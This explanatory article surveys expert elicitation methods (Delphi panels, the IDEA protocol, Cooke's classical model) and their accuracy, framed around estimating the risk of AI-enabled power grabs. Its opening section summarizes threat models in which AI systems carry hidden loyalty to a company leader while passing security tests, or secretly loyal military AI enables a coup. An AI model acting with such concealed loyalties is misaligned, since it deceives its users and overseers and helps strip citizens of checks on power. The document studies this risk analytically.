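# Structured Expert Elicitation for Unprecedented Political Catastrophes: Methods, Accuracy and AI-Enabled Power Grabs

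## What expert elicitation is and why AI-enabled power grabs call for it

Structured expert elicitation is a formal, documented procedure for obtaining and combining expert judgments as numbers. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can look up or measure in time, such as the toxicity of a new chemical in humans or the damage an invasive fish will do to a lake. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardize the practice in 1975 (Colson and Cooke, *Expert Elicitation*, 2018). The practice has since spread to volcanology, public health, ecology and investment banking.

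Researchers now apply expert elicitation to risks from artificial intelligence. Suppose a government, or a company that builds advanced AI, wants to know how likely it is that someone will use AI to take over a country. The answer affects how much to spend on safeguards, who should have access to the strongest systems, and whether one firm should supply all of an army's software. But no such takeover has ever occurred, so there is no past frequency to count, and any estimate will rest on somebody's judgment.

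### The event and its distance from past coups

An AI-enabled power grab is the seizure of control over a state by one person or a small group, made possible by advanced AI. The main account of the idea comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organization Forethought. They have in mind AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power, among them weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. The people they consider most likely to attempt it are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and they think it could happen in an established democracy. (The careers organization 80,000 Hours, in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration*, uses the phrase more widely, for using AI to seize control of any existing institution.)

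Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful ordinary coups between 1950 and 2010, or over three a year, and all of them needed people. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, to explain how coups work. Soldiers do not want to fight their own side, so most of them will go along with whoever seems to be winning. The plotters therefore try to create a shared belief that they have already won. They capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals are with them and occupy a few important buildings. When nobody objects, soldiers take the silence as confirmation. A tenth of an army can succeed if the other nine tenths cannot find out what their comrades think.

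Even so, some soldiers have to obey, many more have to stand aside, and the rest of society has to keep working afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because dissatisfaction was so widespread. An elected leader who dismantles the courts and legislature from within, as happened in Venezuela, also depends on supporters and has to give them a justification they can rally behind. Scholars call this slower process an executive coup.

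Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors that would reduce this dependence on people, and each makes the historical record a less reliable guide.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey only the head of state. Mature democracies have almost no military coups because their soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. We can't infer from this how the robots that might replace those soldiers would behave.

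Another factor is secret loyalty. An AI company's chief executive could have systems built that appear to serve their users and pass security tests but actually serve the executive, and have each generation of systems build the same loyalty into the next. A human conspirator has to sound out colleagues, any of whom may refuse or report the plot. Past coups failed or never started for this reason, which would not apply to an executive with secretly loyal systems. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues judged that this sort of deception was still basic and easy to discover, so this factor depends on how the technology develops.

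The last is exclusive access to powerful systems. If a few people keep the best AI for themselves, their rivals lose the ability to check them. Raising a private army today takes many workers and a long time, so others would notice. Automated design and manufacture would eliminate most of the workers and most of the delay, making the effort easier to hide.

Even so, past coups remain partly informative. Davidson points out on AXRP that if 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. This is Singh's logic with AI systems in place of hesitant officers. Rulers may also be unable to do without people entirely. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, accepts that AI could let autocrats watch or replace disloyal subordinates,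 but argues that somebody must build, maintain and retrain the systems. The ruler cannot evaluate this work, and so comes to depend on a smaller and less transparent group of engineers, who could delay a warning or disable a camera network at the right moment. If Gunitsky is right, the lessons of past coups about buying and losing loyalty still hold, but for fewer people. Gunitsky limits this claim to "at least for the foreseeable future", and reports speaking with a prominent AI researcher who expected full autonomy soon.

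An analyst who wanted an estimate from history alone would thus have to choose between the worldwide rate of coups and the rate in mature democracies, which is close to zero. Both rates count events that required human troops. The size and direction of any adjustment depend on how armies behave in a crisis and on what AI systems will be able to do, and few people know much about both.

### What separates elicitation from a guess or a poll

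Colson and Cooke observe that "expert judgment" can mean asking one expert for a best guess, informally surveying colleagues, or following a formal, documented procedure. They call only the last of these expert elicitation. They complain that pundits and high-level committees ask the public to trust their credentials when they should show a record of accurate predictions.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a careful guess of 23% for the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The pseudonymous writer breaks the figure down by route and says openly that it mixes gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Readers can therefore see where they disagree, but the figure is one person's opinion, and nothing in the paper shows how good that person is at estimating such things. Polling more people would not by itself help,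 because a poll uses a representative sample to find out what a population believes. Expert elicitation uses people's beliefs to learn about the world, so the analyst looks for people who are likely to know.

Before anyone states a probability, analysts write the questions and test them on a few people, so that all the experts will understand them the same way. They also select the experts by criteria that outsiders can inspect, and train them to express uncertainty in numbers. Each expert then gives an estimate and the reasoning behind it. In many protocols, the experts read one another's reasoning and revise their estimates. The analysts combine the estimates by a stated rule and publish the whole record.

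Stating the rule for combining estimates in advance matters because different rules can give different results. If three experts put the chance of a power grab at 1%, 5% and 30%, their mean is 12% and their median is 5%. An analyst who chose the rule after seeing the estimates could report whichever figure was more convenient.

The healthcare task force report *Recommendations on the use of structured expert elicitation* describes five ready-made protocols. They include Delphi panels, which revise anonymous answers over several rounds, Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers, and the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA to estimate how much language models add to particular dangers. After some simple calibration exercises, each expert gives a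 best guess and a range around it, and skilled forecasters question the experts about their reasons during the discussion. These steps are partly meant to reduce overconfidence. Experts may also give too much weight to a recent, well-publicized failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). AI-enabled power grabs are now a much-discussed theoretical risk, at least among people who study AI safety, so it is useful to have the experts' reasoning in writing.

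A study can have most of this structure without testing its experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study in which 272 AI experts assessed 24 risks, including "power centralization". The experts gave reasons and saw those of their peers. The study's probabilities are panel averages, which the researchers say summarize what the experts believe and are not calibrated real-world frequencies.

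### Keeping score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Likewise, if a well-calibrated expert gives ten ranges and is 90% sure of each, about nine should contain the true value. Analysts measure calibration with calibration questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the analysts know or soon will.

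Calibration alone is not enough. If coups occurred in 2% of countries each year, a forecaster who said 2% for every country every year would be perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone who wanted to know which governments were in danger. The Brier score also takes account of how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who makes three predictions:

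| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president leaves office this year | 80% | Happened (1) | 0.04 |
| A coup attempt occurs in a given country | 30% | Did not happen (0) | 0.09 |
| A legislature passes an emergency law | 60% | Did not happen (0) | 0.36 |

The average is 0.49 / 3, or about 0.16. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Most of the error came from the emergency law, where the forecaster thought the wrong outcome was more likely.

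Squaring the error encourages honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Honest reporting always gives the best expected score, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

A forecast can be scored only if someone can say whether the event happened. Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding this, and they are hard to write for power grabs. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne define a coup attempt, roughly, as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) adopts their definition as a clean end point, on the ground that AI systems can contribute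 to a coup but cannot turn an event into one merely by coordinating. However, the definition leaves out much of what Davidson and colleagues fear. It excludes a president who uses AI to hollow out the courts and stays in office, because nobody has been unseated, and the head of an AI company, who is not part of the state. A broader rule would have to specify when a leader has removed the last real check on power, a moment Davidson concedes is fuzzy in an executive coup, and how large a part AI must have played.

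Loose criteria cause problems even when nobody plans to score the answers. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The researchers acknowledge that experts may have focused on different harms and that the thresholds may not be equivalent. If two experts both answered 10% for power centralization, one may have been thinking of a financial loss and the other of a permanent dictatorship.

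Many forecasts about AI are also conditional: they give a probability on the assumption that some other event occurs. The 23% from nonplus assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. To get an overall probability one needs the chance of the condition, C, as well:

P(event) = P(C) × P(event | C) + P(not C) × P(event | not C)

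The first term contributes about 9 percentage points for a reader who thinks the condition has a 40% chance of being true, and about 2 for one who gives it 10%. Quoting the 23% without its condition would mislead both. If the condition never comes true, no one can score the forecast.

Superforecasters are generalist forecasters selected for their record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They came to attention through several years of scored forecasts, and their name goes back to the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting competition run from the University of Pennsylvania. They seldom have special knowledge of armies or machine learning, but they have practice in turning scattered evidence into probabilities, and others have checked their results. AI researchers and political scientists usually have the subject knowledge but no comparable forecasting record. Participants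 at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that there are few experts, and that few of them have expertise in both AI development and the domains at risk.

### What the evidence has to establish

Before relying on a panel's probability for an AI-enabled power grab, one would want to know how accurate people like its members are on questions with known outcomes. Researchers can measure this by comparing forecasts of elections, wars, coups and AI benchmark results with what happened.

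A good score on the measurable questions does not show that an expert will also be accurate about an event nobody has seen. Accuracy often fails to carry over even between more ordinary questions. Colson and Cooke report that an expert's performance on almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, does not predict performance on the questions that matter in the expert's own field. Their ideal target for elicitation is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which is measurable in theory though not in practice, and for which data from other organisms may give experts a starting point. Their opposite extreme is questions about the behavior of a god, for which no relevant science or related measurement exists. They also relay a warning that there may be no predictive expertise to elicit when an outcome depends heavily on behavior.

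The risk of an AI-enabled power grab can be only partly assessed from measurements. Researchers can measure related developments, namely military coups, the erosion of democracies by elected leaders and progress in AI. But the risk also depends heavily on how a few ambitious people, and everyone who might stop them, would behave.

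## Delphi panels and what controlled studies show about them

The Delphi method began in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, who worked there, wanted better estimates from a group of experts than an ordinary meeting would produce. Several later protocols, including IDEA, adapt the method.

### The RAND bombing study

Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by three quarters. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Dalkey and Helmer's report stayed secret for ten years, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer,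 1963) later described the experiment publicly.

The experts received data on production and the locations of targets, and answered questionnaires anonymously in five rounds, a week apart. Between rounds they saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own. *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* (Mukherjee, 2017) reports that answers ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs in the first round, with a median of 200, and from 167 to 360 in the fifth, with a median of 276. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

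Nobody could tell whether 276 was closer to the truth than 200. Mukherjee points out that the experts may have agreed on a completely wrong number. They may also have talked to one another during the week between rounds. A panel on AI-enabled power grabs would have the same problems.

### How a Delphi panel works

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, had three complaints about meetings. The person who talks most has the most influence, even though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the discussion serves the members' own interests rather than solving the problem. And people give in to the majority. In a Delphi, panelists therefore answer anonymously, a facilitator controls what they learn about one another's answers, and the group's estimate is an average, so the panelists don't have to reach agreement.

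Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the full procedure. It starts with an open questionnaire, in which the panelists name the issues they consider important. The facilitator turns these into precise questions, and in the next round each panelist answers them privately with numbers. The facilitator sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Panelists may revise their estimates, and the facilitator may ask those in the lowest or highest quarter to explain their answers in writing. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. The mean or median of the final answers becomes the panel's estimate.

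Suppose a panel is estimating the chance of a coup attempt in some country next year, and half of the answers fall between 3% and 12%. A panelist who answered 30% would see this range and could either lower the estimate or give a reason for it. If the reason were good, such as a recent purge of officers that the others had not heard about, the rest of the panel could raise their estimates.

Most Delphi studies are simpler than this. Facilitators usually write the questions themselves and stop after one or two revisions, and many never ask for reasons. Rowe and Wright recommend about three rounds, because panelists tend to drop out as the rounds go on. They also recommend between five and 20 experts from different specialties, but there is little evidence on panel size. Two experiments with panels of three to 11 people found no clear differences in accuracy. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi on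 AI risks had 272 experts, far more than Rowe and Wright recommend.

### Comparisons with simple averaging and open discussion

A Delphi takes more time than averaging the replies to one questionnaire, so it ought to give better estimates. Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments that compared the two methods. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, and two more found no substantial difference. Compared with ordinary group discussion, Delphi did better in five studies and worse in one. Two others found a tie, and in one the result depended on the task.

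The 12–2 score makes Delphi look better than it is. Only five of the 12 studies reported statistically significant improvements, and two of those five may have analyzed the same data. In the other seven, Delphi's advantage was inconsistent, could have been due to chance, or appeared only under certain conditions. A count of studies also treats a tiny gain the same as a large one, so it doesn't show how much the extra rounds improve accuracy.

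Dalkey's own experiments give a better idea of the size of the benefit. The participants, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They didn't know the answers but knew enough to estimate them, and the researchers could check the estimates.

| Comparison | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
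| Group median after feedback, against the first-round median (11 groups) | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Delphi median, against the consensus of a face-to-face group | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| One group of 23 after feedback, against its first answers | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| The same 23 after discussion in small groups, against their answers after feedback | 9 | 3 | 8 |

Feedback changed the median on 140 questions, improving it on 64% of them and making it worse on the rest. If feedback had been as likely to hurt as to help, the chance of a result this lopsided would have been less than 1%. But Dalkey describes the overall improvement as small. One reason is that many first-round medians were already close to the truth, which left little room to improve.

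The results on discussion are weaker. The 13–7 advantage over face-to-face groups came from only ten people and was not statistically significant. Dalkey also describes an experiment by Campbell in which graduate students made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and the students who used whatever methods they preferred were more accurate on two. When Campbell then had the Delphi groups discuss some of the indices face to face, most of their answers got worse. The informal groups' answers improved slightly more often than not after similar discussion. Dalkey concluded that discussion had no advantage over averaging and probably did some harm, though he wanted more experiments.

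The cause of the improvement between rounds is also unclear. Some researchers asked control groups to estimate again without giving them any feedback. Rowe and Wright report that feedback was superfluous or even harmful in these comparisons. Part of a Delphi's benefit may therefore come from making people think about the question twice, which a survey could do without a panel.

A few studies bear more directly on forecasting political events. Parenté and colleagues found that further rounds improved predictions of when an event would occur but not of whether it would occur. Brockhoff's Delphi groups were more accurate than discussion groups on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, though the forecasts may simply have been harder. Jolson and Rossow found that panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. The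 main question about an AI-enabled power grab is whether it will happen, and most panelists would be outside their field on either the AI or the politics.

In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) rejected conventional Delphi as unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires. That verdict now looks too harsh, because nine of the 12 favorable studies in Rowe and Wright's review appeared after it. However, Rowe and Wright concede that researchers have tested many different and simplified versions of Delphi, often on students, and that results from one version may not apply to another. The evidence supports a modest expectation that a Delphi will be more accurate than the average of a single round of estimates on questions the panelists know something about.

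### Why agreement can grow faster than accuracy

The answers in a Delphi nearly always move closer together, but this doesn't necessarily mean the panel is approaching the truth. If five panelists put the chance of some event at 1%, 4%, 10%, 20% and 40%, the median is 10%. If each of them then moves halfway toward the median, the answers become 5.5%, 7%, 10%, 15% and 25%. The range has halved but the median is still 10%, so if the true figure was 3%, the panel's estimate is as wrong as before. Dalkey notes that the median moves only if somebody goes past it.

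Dalkey divided the participants on each question into holdouts, who kept their first answers, and swingers, who changed them. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate, so when the swingers moved toward the middle, they brought the group's average closer to that of the holdouts and thus usually closer to the truth. This accounted for part of the groups' improvement. Participants whose answers were far from the truth also tended to change more than others at the same distance from the median, as if they had some further knowledge. But distance from the median affected how much participants changed their answers far more than distance from the truth did.

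Before any feedback, the questions with the widest spread of answers also had the largest average errors, so disagreement was a useful warning. Feedback made it less reliable. The second-round answers were closer together, but their errors had not fallen in proportion, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. An estimate of about 5% is better evidence when seven experts reach it without ever seeing one another's work than when they reach it after several rounds of looking at the group's median.

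The kind of feedback may affect accuracy. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some participants the group's averages, others the group's reasons, and others nothing. Participants who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. Those who saw averages made larger changes, which did not tend to improve accuracy. Dalkey had found no benefit from reasons, but in his test only the people with outlying answers had to give them. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend collecting reasons from everyone, since two people may give the same number for different reasons.

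### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps Delphi's private estimates but lets experts talk to one another between rounds. Rowe and Wright reviewed studies comparing Delphi with an older procedure of this type, the nominal group technique. Two studies favored the nominal group technique, one favored Delphi, and three found no notable difference. Discussion lets experts question one another's reasons, but it also gives an advantage to whoever speaks best.

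In the procedure that Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020) describe in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, the organizers recruit a diverse group, and each member researches the question and makes a private estimate. The members then see one another's estimates and discuss them, in person or by email. Afterwards each member makes a second private estimate, and the analysts combine these, usually weighting them equally.

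When the question concerns a quantity, the analysts usually ask for four numbers in a fixed order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. the best estimate
4. how confident the expert is, in percent, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

The order of the questions is meant to prevent anchoring. People who give a best estimate first tend to set the ends of the range too close to it. Experts also choose their own level of confidence, whereas many other methods ask them for the values at fixed probabilities, such as 5% and 95%. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that the four questions reduce overconfidence compared with asking for values at fixed probabilities.

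Since the confidence levels differ, analysts usually stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level before averaging them. Suppose an expert's best estimate is that 20 officers would join a plot, and the expert is 60% confident that the number is between 10 and 40. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The new range is 5 to 50. This is a rule of thumb, because the expert's range may not widen in proportion to the confidence level.

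In IDEA, the experts discuss the question to exchange evidence and make sure they understand it the same way. They do not have to agree, and the final calculation works however far apart they remain. Delphi differs from IDEA less on this point than is sometimes suggested. Rowe and Wright warn against running extra Delphi rounds to force a consensus when panelists have good grounds for differing, and Dalkey used a calculated average to remove the pressure to conform.

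*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) reports the test of IDEA closest to the subject of power grabs. Participants predicted geopolitical events, and IDEA performed well compared with an equally weighted average of forecasts and a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. This test is more relevant than an experiment with almanac questions, but the events were ordinary enough that researchers could collect the results before the project ended.

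Hemming and colleagues draw on an ecology test in which 76 participants, in eight randomly formed groups, forecast physical and biological outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. From this and earlier research, they conclude that a group's equally weighted estimate is often at least as accurate as that of its middle-ranked member, and that its ranges are better calibrated. An individual sometimes beats the group, but age, experience and reputation rarely predict who will. These findings support using a group more strongly than they support group discussion, because a single-round survey without discussion also benefits from averaging.

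### A workshop on a government-led AI project

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used IDEA to forecast how the US government would take part in building advanced AI. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney) describes the three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The experts' past employers included the Department of Defense, the CIA and AI companies. The question is relevant to power grabs because it concerns who would control a very powerful system, though a government-led project would not itself be a power grab.

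Participants estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the first AI system capable of speeding up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. Anderson-Samways and Delaney defined a tenfold speedup as a leading research team achieving in one week what it would otherwise achieve in ten. They counted a project as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop developing the system and also acquires the finished model. A law requiring a company to hand over a copy afterwards would not be enough.

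After some training in forecasting, the participants entered their estimates and reasons in an app. They then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms, along with data on 35 past American innovations, and could revise their own. After a discussion led by a facilitator from RAND, they made their final estimates.

| Final estimate | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led project, all 11 participants | 34% |
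| Forecasters only | 28% |
| Policy experts only | 40% |
| Average of the participants' 90% intervals | 11–61% |

Participants also split the 34% by type of project, giving 14% to a consortium of several laboratories, 9% to a single private contractor, 4% to a government laboratory, 4% to a company nationalized partway through, and 3% to a company working under legal compulsion. For 10 of the 11 participants, the parts added up to within one percentage point of their overall estimate.

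The organizers told participants to imagine an ideal superforecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain that person's forecast. The 90% interval of 11–61% therefore describes how far better information might move the forecast. A measurable quantity can turn out to lie outside its interval, but the government will either lead the project or not, so no outcome could show that this interval was wrong. Some of IDEA's developers recommend asking for such ranges only to make people consider how they might be mistaken, and then discarding them.

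The workshop did clear up at least one misunderstanding. Another question asked how likely the military or an intelligence agency would be to control a government-led project, assuming one existed. Several participants at first overlooked the assumption, which made their early answers invalid. The final average was 46%. A one-round survey would have included the invalid answers in its result.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the workshop changed few minds on the main question, and they report an R² of 0.9 between initial and final estimates. R² measures how well a straight line through the initial estimates predicts the final ones, with 1 as a perfect fit. The 0.9 shows that people who started high mostly ended high, but it does not measure how far they moved. If three participants started at 10%, 30% and 50%, R² would be 1 if each went up by ten points, and also if they ended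 at 20%, 30% and 40%, with half of their disagreement gone. Better evidence for lack of movement is that individual changes were small on average and that the average interval went from 49 points wide to 50.

Still, eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates because of the historical data. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects in the data and 57% of the technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, but only 23% of notable past AI developments. With all five categories weighted equally, a statistical tool the organizers supplied gave 59%, far above most participants' first estimates. In a classic Delphi, panelists see only one another's views, but here the organizers also chose which history to show. A panel that had seen only the AI cases might well have moved less, or in the other direction.

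Anderson-Samways and Delaney take the lack of convergence as a sign that the uncertainty is hard to resolve. They may be right, and forecasters and experts in a 2022 tournament on existential risk also failed to persuade each other. But the workshop participants may also have already known the main arguments, needed more than three hours, or disliked backing down. These explanations are hard to separate because the workshop had no control group that made a second estimate without discussion.

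The lack of movement also doesn't show whether 34% is a good estimate. Dalkey's holdouts were more accurate than the people who changed their minds, so refusing to move doesn't prove that someone is wrong, and a panel that had converged on 34% could have been just as wrong. The disagreement does show readers that the figure is an average of quite different views. They might prefer the forecasters' 28% or the policy experts' 40%, depending on which group they trust more. The organizers gave all 11 participants equal weight and did not score them on questions with known answers, so the workshop provides no evidence about which group to trust.

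## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by their answers to questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model in the 1980s to provide evidence about which experts to trust. Every expert answers the questions the analyst wants answered, called target questions, and a set of calibration questions with known answers. Experts who do well on the calibration questions get more weight on the target questions. The name refers to classical hypothesis testing, because the model treats each expert's probabilities as a hypothesis and measures how well the data support it.

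### Scoring the experts

For each question, an expert gives three numbers, called quantiles. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, 50% below the second and 95% below the third. If the question is how many days will pass before the next coup attempt anywhere in the world, an expert might answer 5, 60 and 250.

These numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, true values will fall into the intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas for testing this. The analyst counts how many of the N true values fell into each interval and divides by N to get the observed shares, s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The relative information of s with respect to p measures how far apart they are:

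I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The result is zero when s equals p and grows as they move apart.

The analyst then multiplies I(s, p) by 2N. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, the product approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a draw from this distribution is at least as large as the expert's result. A score near 1 means the true answers fit the expert's stated probabilities well, and a score near 0 means a mismatch this large would be very unlikely if those probabilities were right.

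Suppose that an expert answers ten questions and the interval counts are (0, 5, 5, 0). Then:

I(s, p) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.105

2 × 10 × 0.105 = 2.11

A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2.11 about 55% of the time, so the expert's statistical accuracy is 0.55. All ten true values fell inside the expert's 90% ranges, which should have held about nine, so the discrepancy is small. A second expert has counts of (3, 2, 2, 3), so six of the ten true values fell outside the 90% ranges. For this expert, I(s, p) is 0.751, the product is 15.0 and the statistical accuracy is about 0.002.

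Small differences between scores mean little. With ten questions, the best possible score is 0.83, from counts of (1, 4, 4, 1). Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts who gave identical ranges but scored 0.83 and 0.39. The second expert scored lower because four of their medians exactly equalled the true values, and the model counts a true value equal to the median as part of the interval below it. The chi-square distribution is also only approximate with so few questions. Hanea and Nane therefore suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

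An expert could get a good statistical accuracy by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also calculates an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the span from the lowest to the highest quantile that any expert gave, including the true value if it is known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of this span that the expert's four intervals take up, the score for the question is:

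0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

The expert's information score is the average over all questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and answers of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The true value barely affects this score, so an expert can have a high information score and still be wrong.

### Turning scores into weights

An expert's raw weight is statistical accuracy multiplied by information, provided that statistical accuracy reaches a cut-off. Below the cut-off, the weight is zero. Dividing each raw weight by the total gives the expert's share. The table adds a third expert to the two above:

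| Expert | Interval counts | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 5, 5, 0) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.303 | 40% |
| B | (3, 2, 2, 3) | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| C | (1, 6, 2, 1) | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.452 | 60% |

Expert B's narrow ranges do not make up for how often they miss the true answer. Statistical accuracy scores can differ a thousandfold or more within a panel, while the highest information score is seldom more than a few times the lowest, so statistical accuracy mostly determines who gets any weight. Information affects the relative weights of experts who are acceptably calibrated, such as A and C.

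To combine the answers, the analyst turns each expert's three quantiles into a probability distribution by spreading the probability evenly within each interval, then takes the weighted average of the distributions. Suppose the distributions for A, B and C imply chances of 20%, 70% and 10% that some quantity will exceed a dangerous level. Equal weighting gives a combined chance of 33%, and performance weighting gives 14%.

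The analyst averages the experts' distributions rather than their quantiles, because averaging quantiles can produce a range that every expert considers unlikely. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6. Averaging the distributions keeps most of the probability in the two ranges the experts gave.

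The analyst sets the cut-off by comparing the possible options, which in the example are to keep all three experts, drop B, or keep only A. The analyst computes the combined distribution for each option, scores it on the calibration questions as though it were another expert, and keeps the option with the highest product of statistical accuracy and information. Some cut-off is necessary to make the scoring rule strictly proper in the long run, which means that experts maximise their expected long-run score only by stating their true beliefs. In a common variant, the analyst recalculates the information score for each question, so an expert who gives a wide range on one question has less influence on that question.

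This procedure often gives most of the panel no weight. In a study of melting ice sheets, only two of ten experts received any. Hanea and Nane reply that an expert with zero weight can still be valuable, because everybody's answers help to set the range of values used in the model. When they removed one of the zero-weight experts from the ice-sheet panel, the combination's statistical accuracy fell from 0.7 to 0.3. Even so, a government that convened a panel on AI-enabled power grabs would have to justify publishing what amounted to two people's opinions.

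### Results on the questions that set the weights

In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens published the data from 45 studies, a collection now known as the Delft database. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons to discount this result: Cooke and Goossens compared the methods using the model's own formula, and on the same questions used to set the weights.

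*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analyzed 33 newer studies, conducted between 2006 and March 2015. Each had between four and 21 experts and between seven and 17 calibration questions, on subjects such as volcanoes, invasive carp and airport safety. On the questions that set the weights, performance weighting again beat equal weighting in all but one study, and its score was typically 3.4 times as high. In 12 of the 33 studies, the question-by-question variant of performance weighting gave all the weight to the best single expert.

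Most experts do badly on these tests. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the collection to 49 studies and found that only 133 of the 516 experts (26%) had a statistical accuracy of at least 0.05. Most panels had one or two such experts, but nobody could have identified them without the calibration questions.

Experts who scored well might just have been lucky. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times, giving each imaginary expert a random mix of the real experts' answers. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would produce about two or three such studies. Some experts are therefore better than others at judging their own uncertainty. However, the researchers estimate that this conclusion would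 be wrong for about 22% of the studies, so some panels may have no real differences between experts for the weighting to use.

### Results on new questions

An analyst needs weights that work on the target questions, but the answers to those questions seldom become available. Colson and Cooke describe a substitute test that Robert Clemen proposed in 2008. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily have happened by chance.

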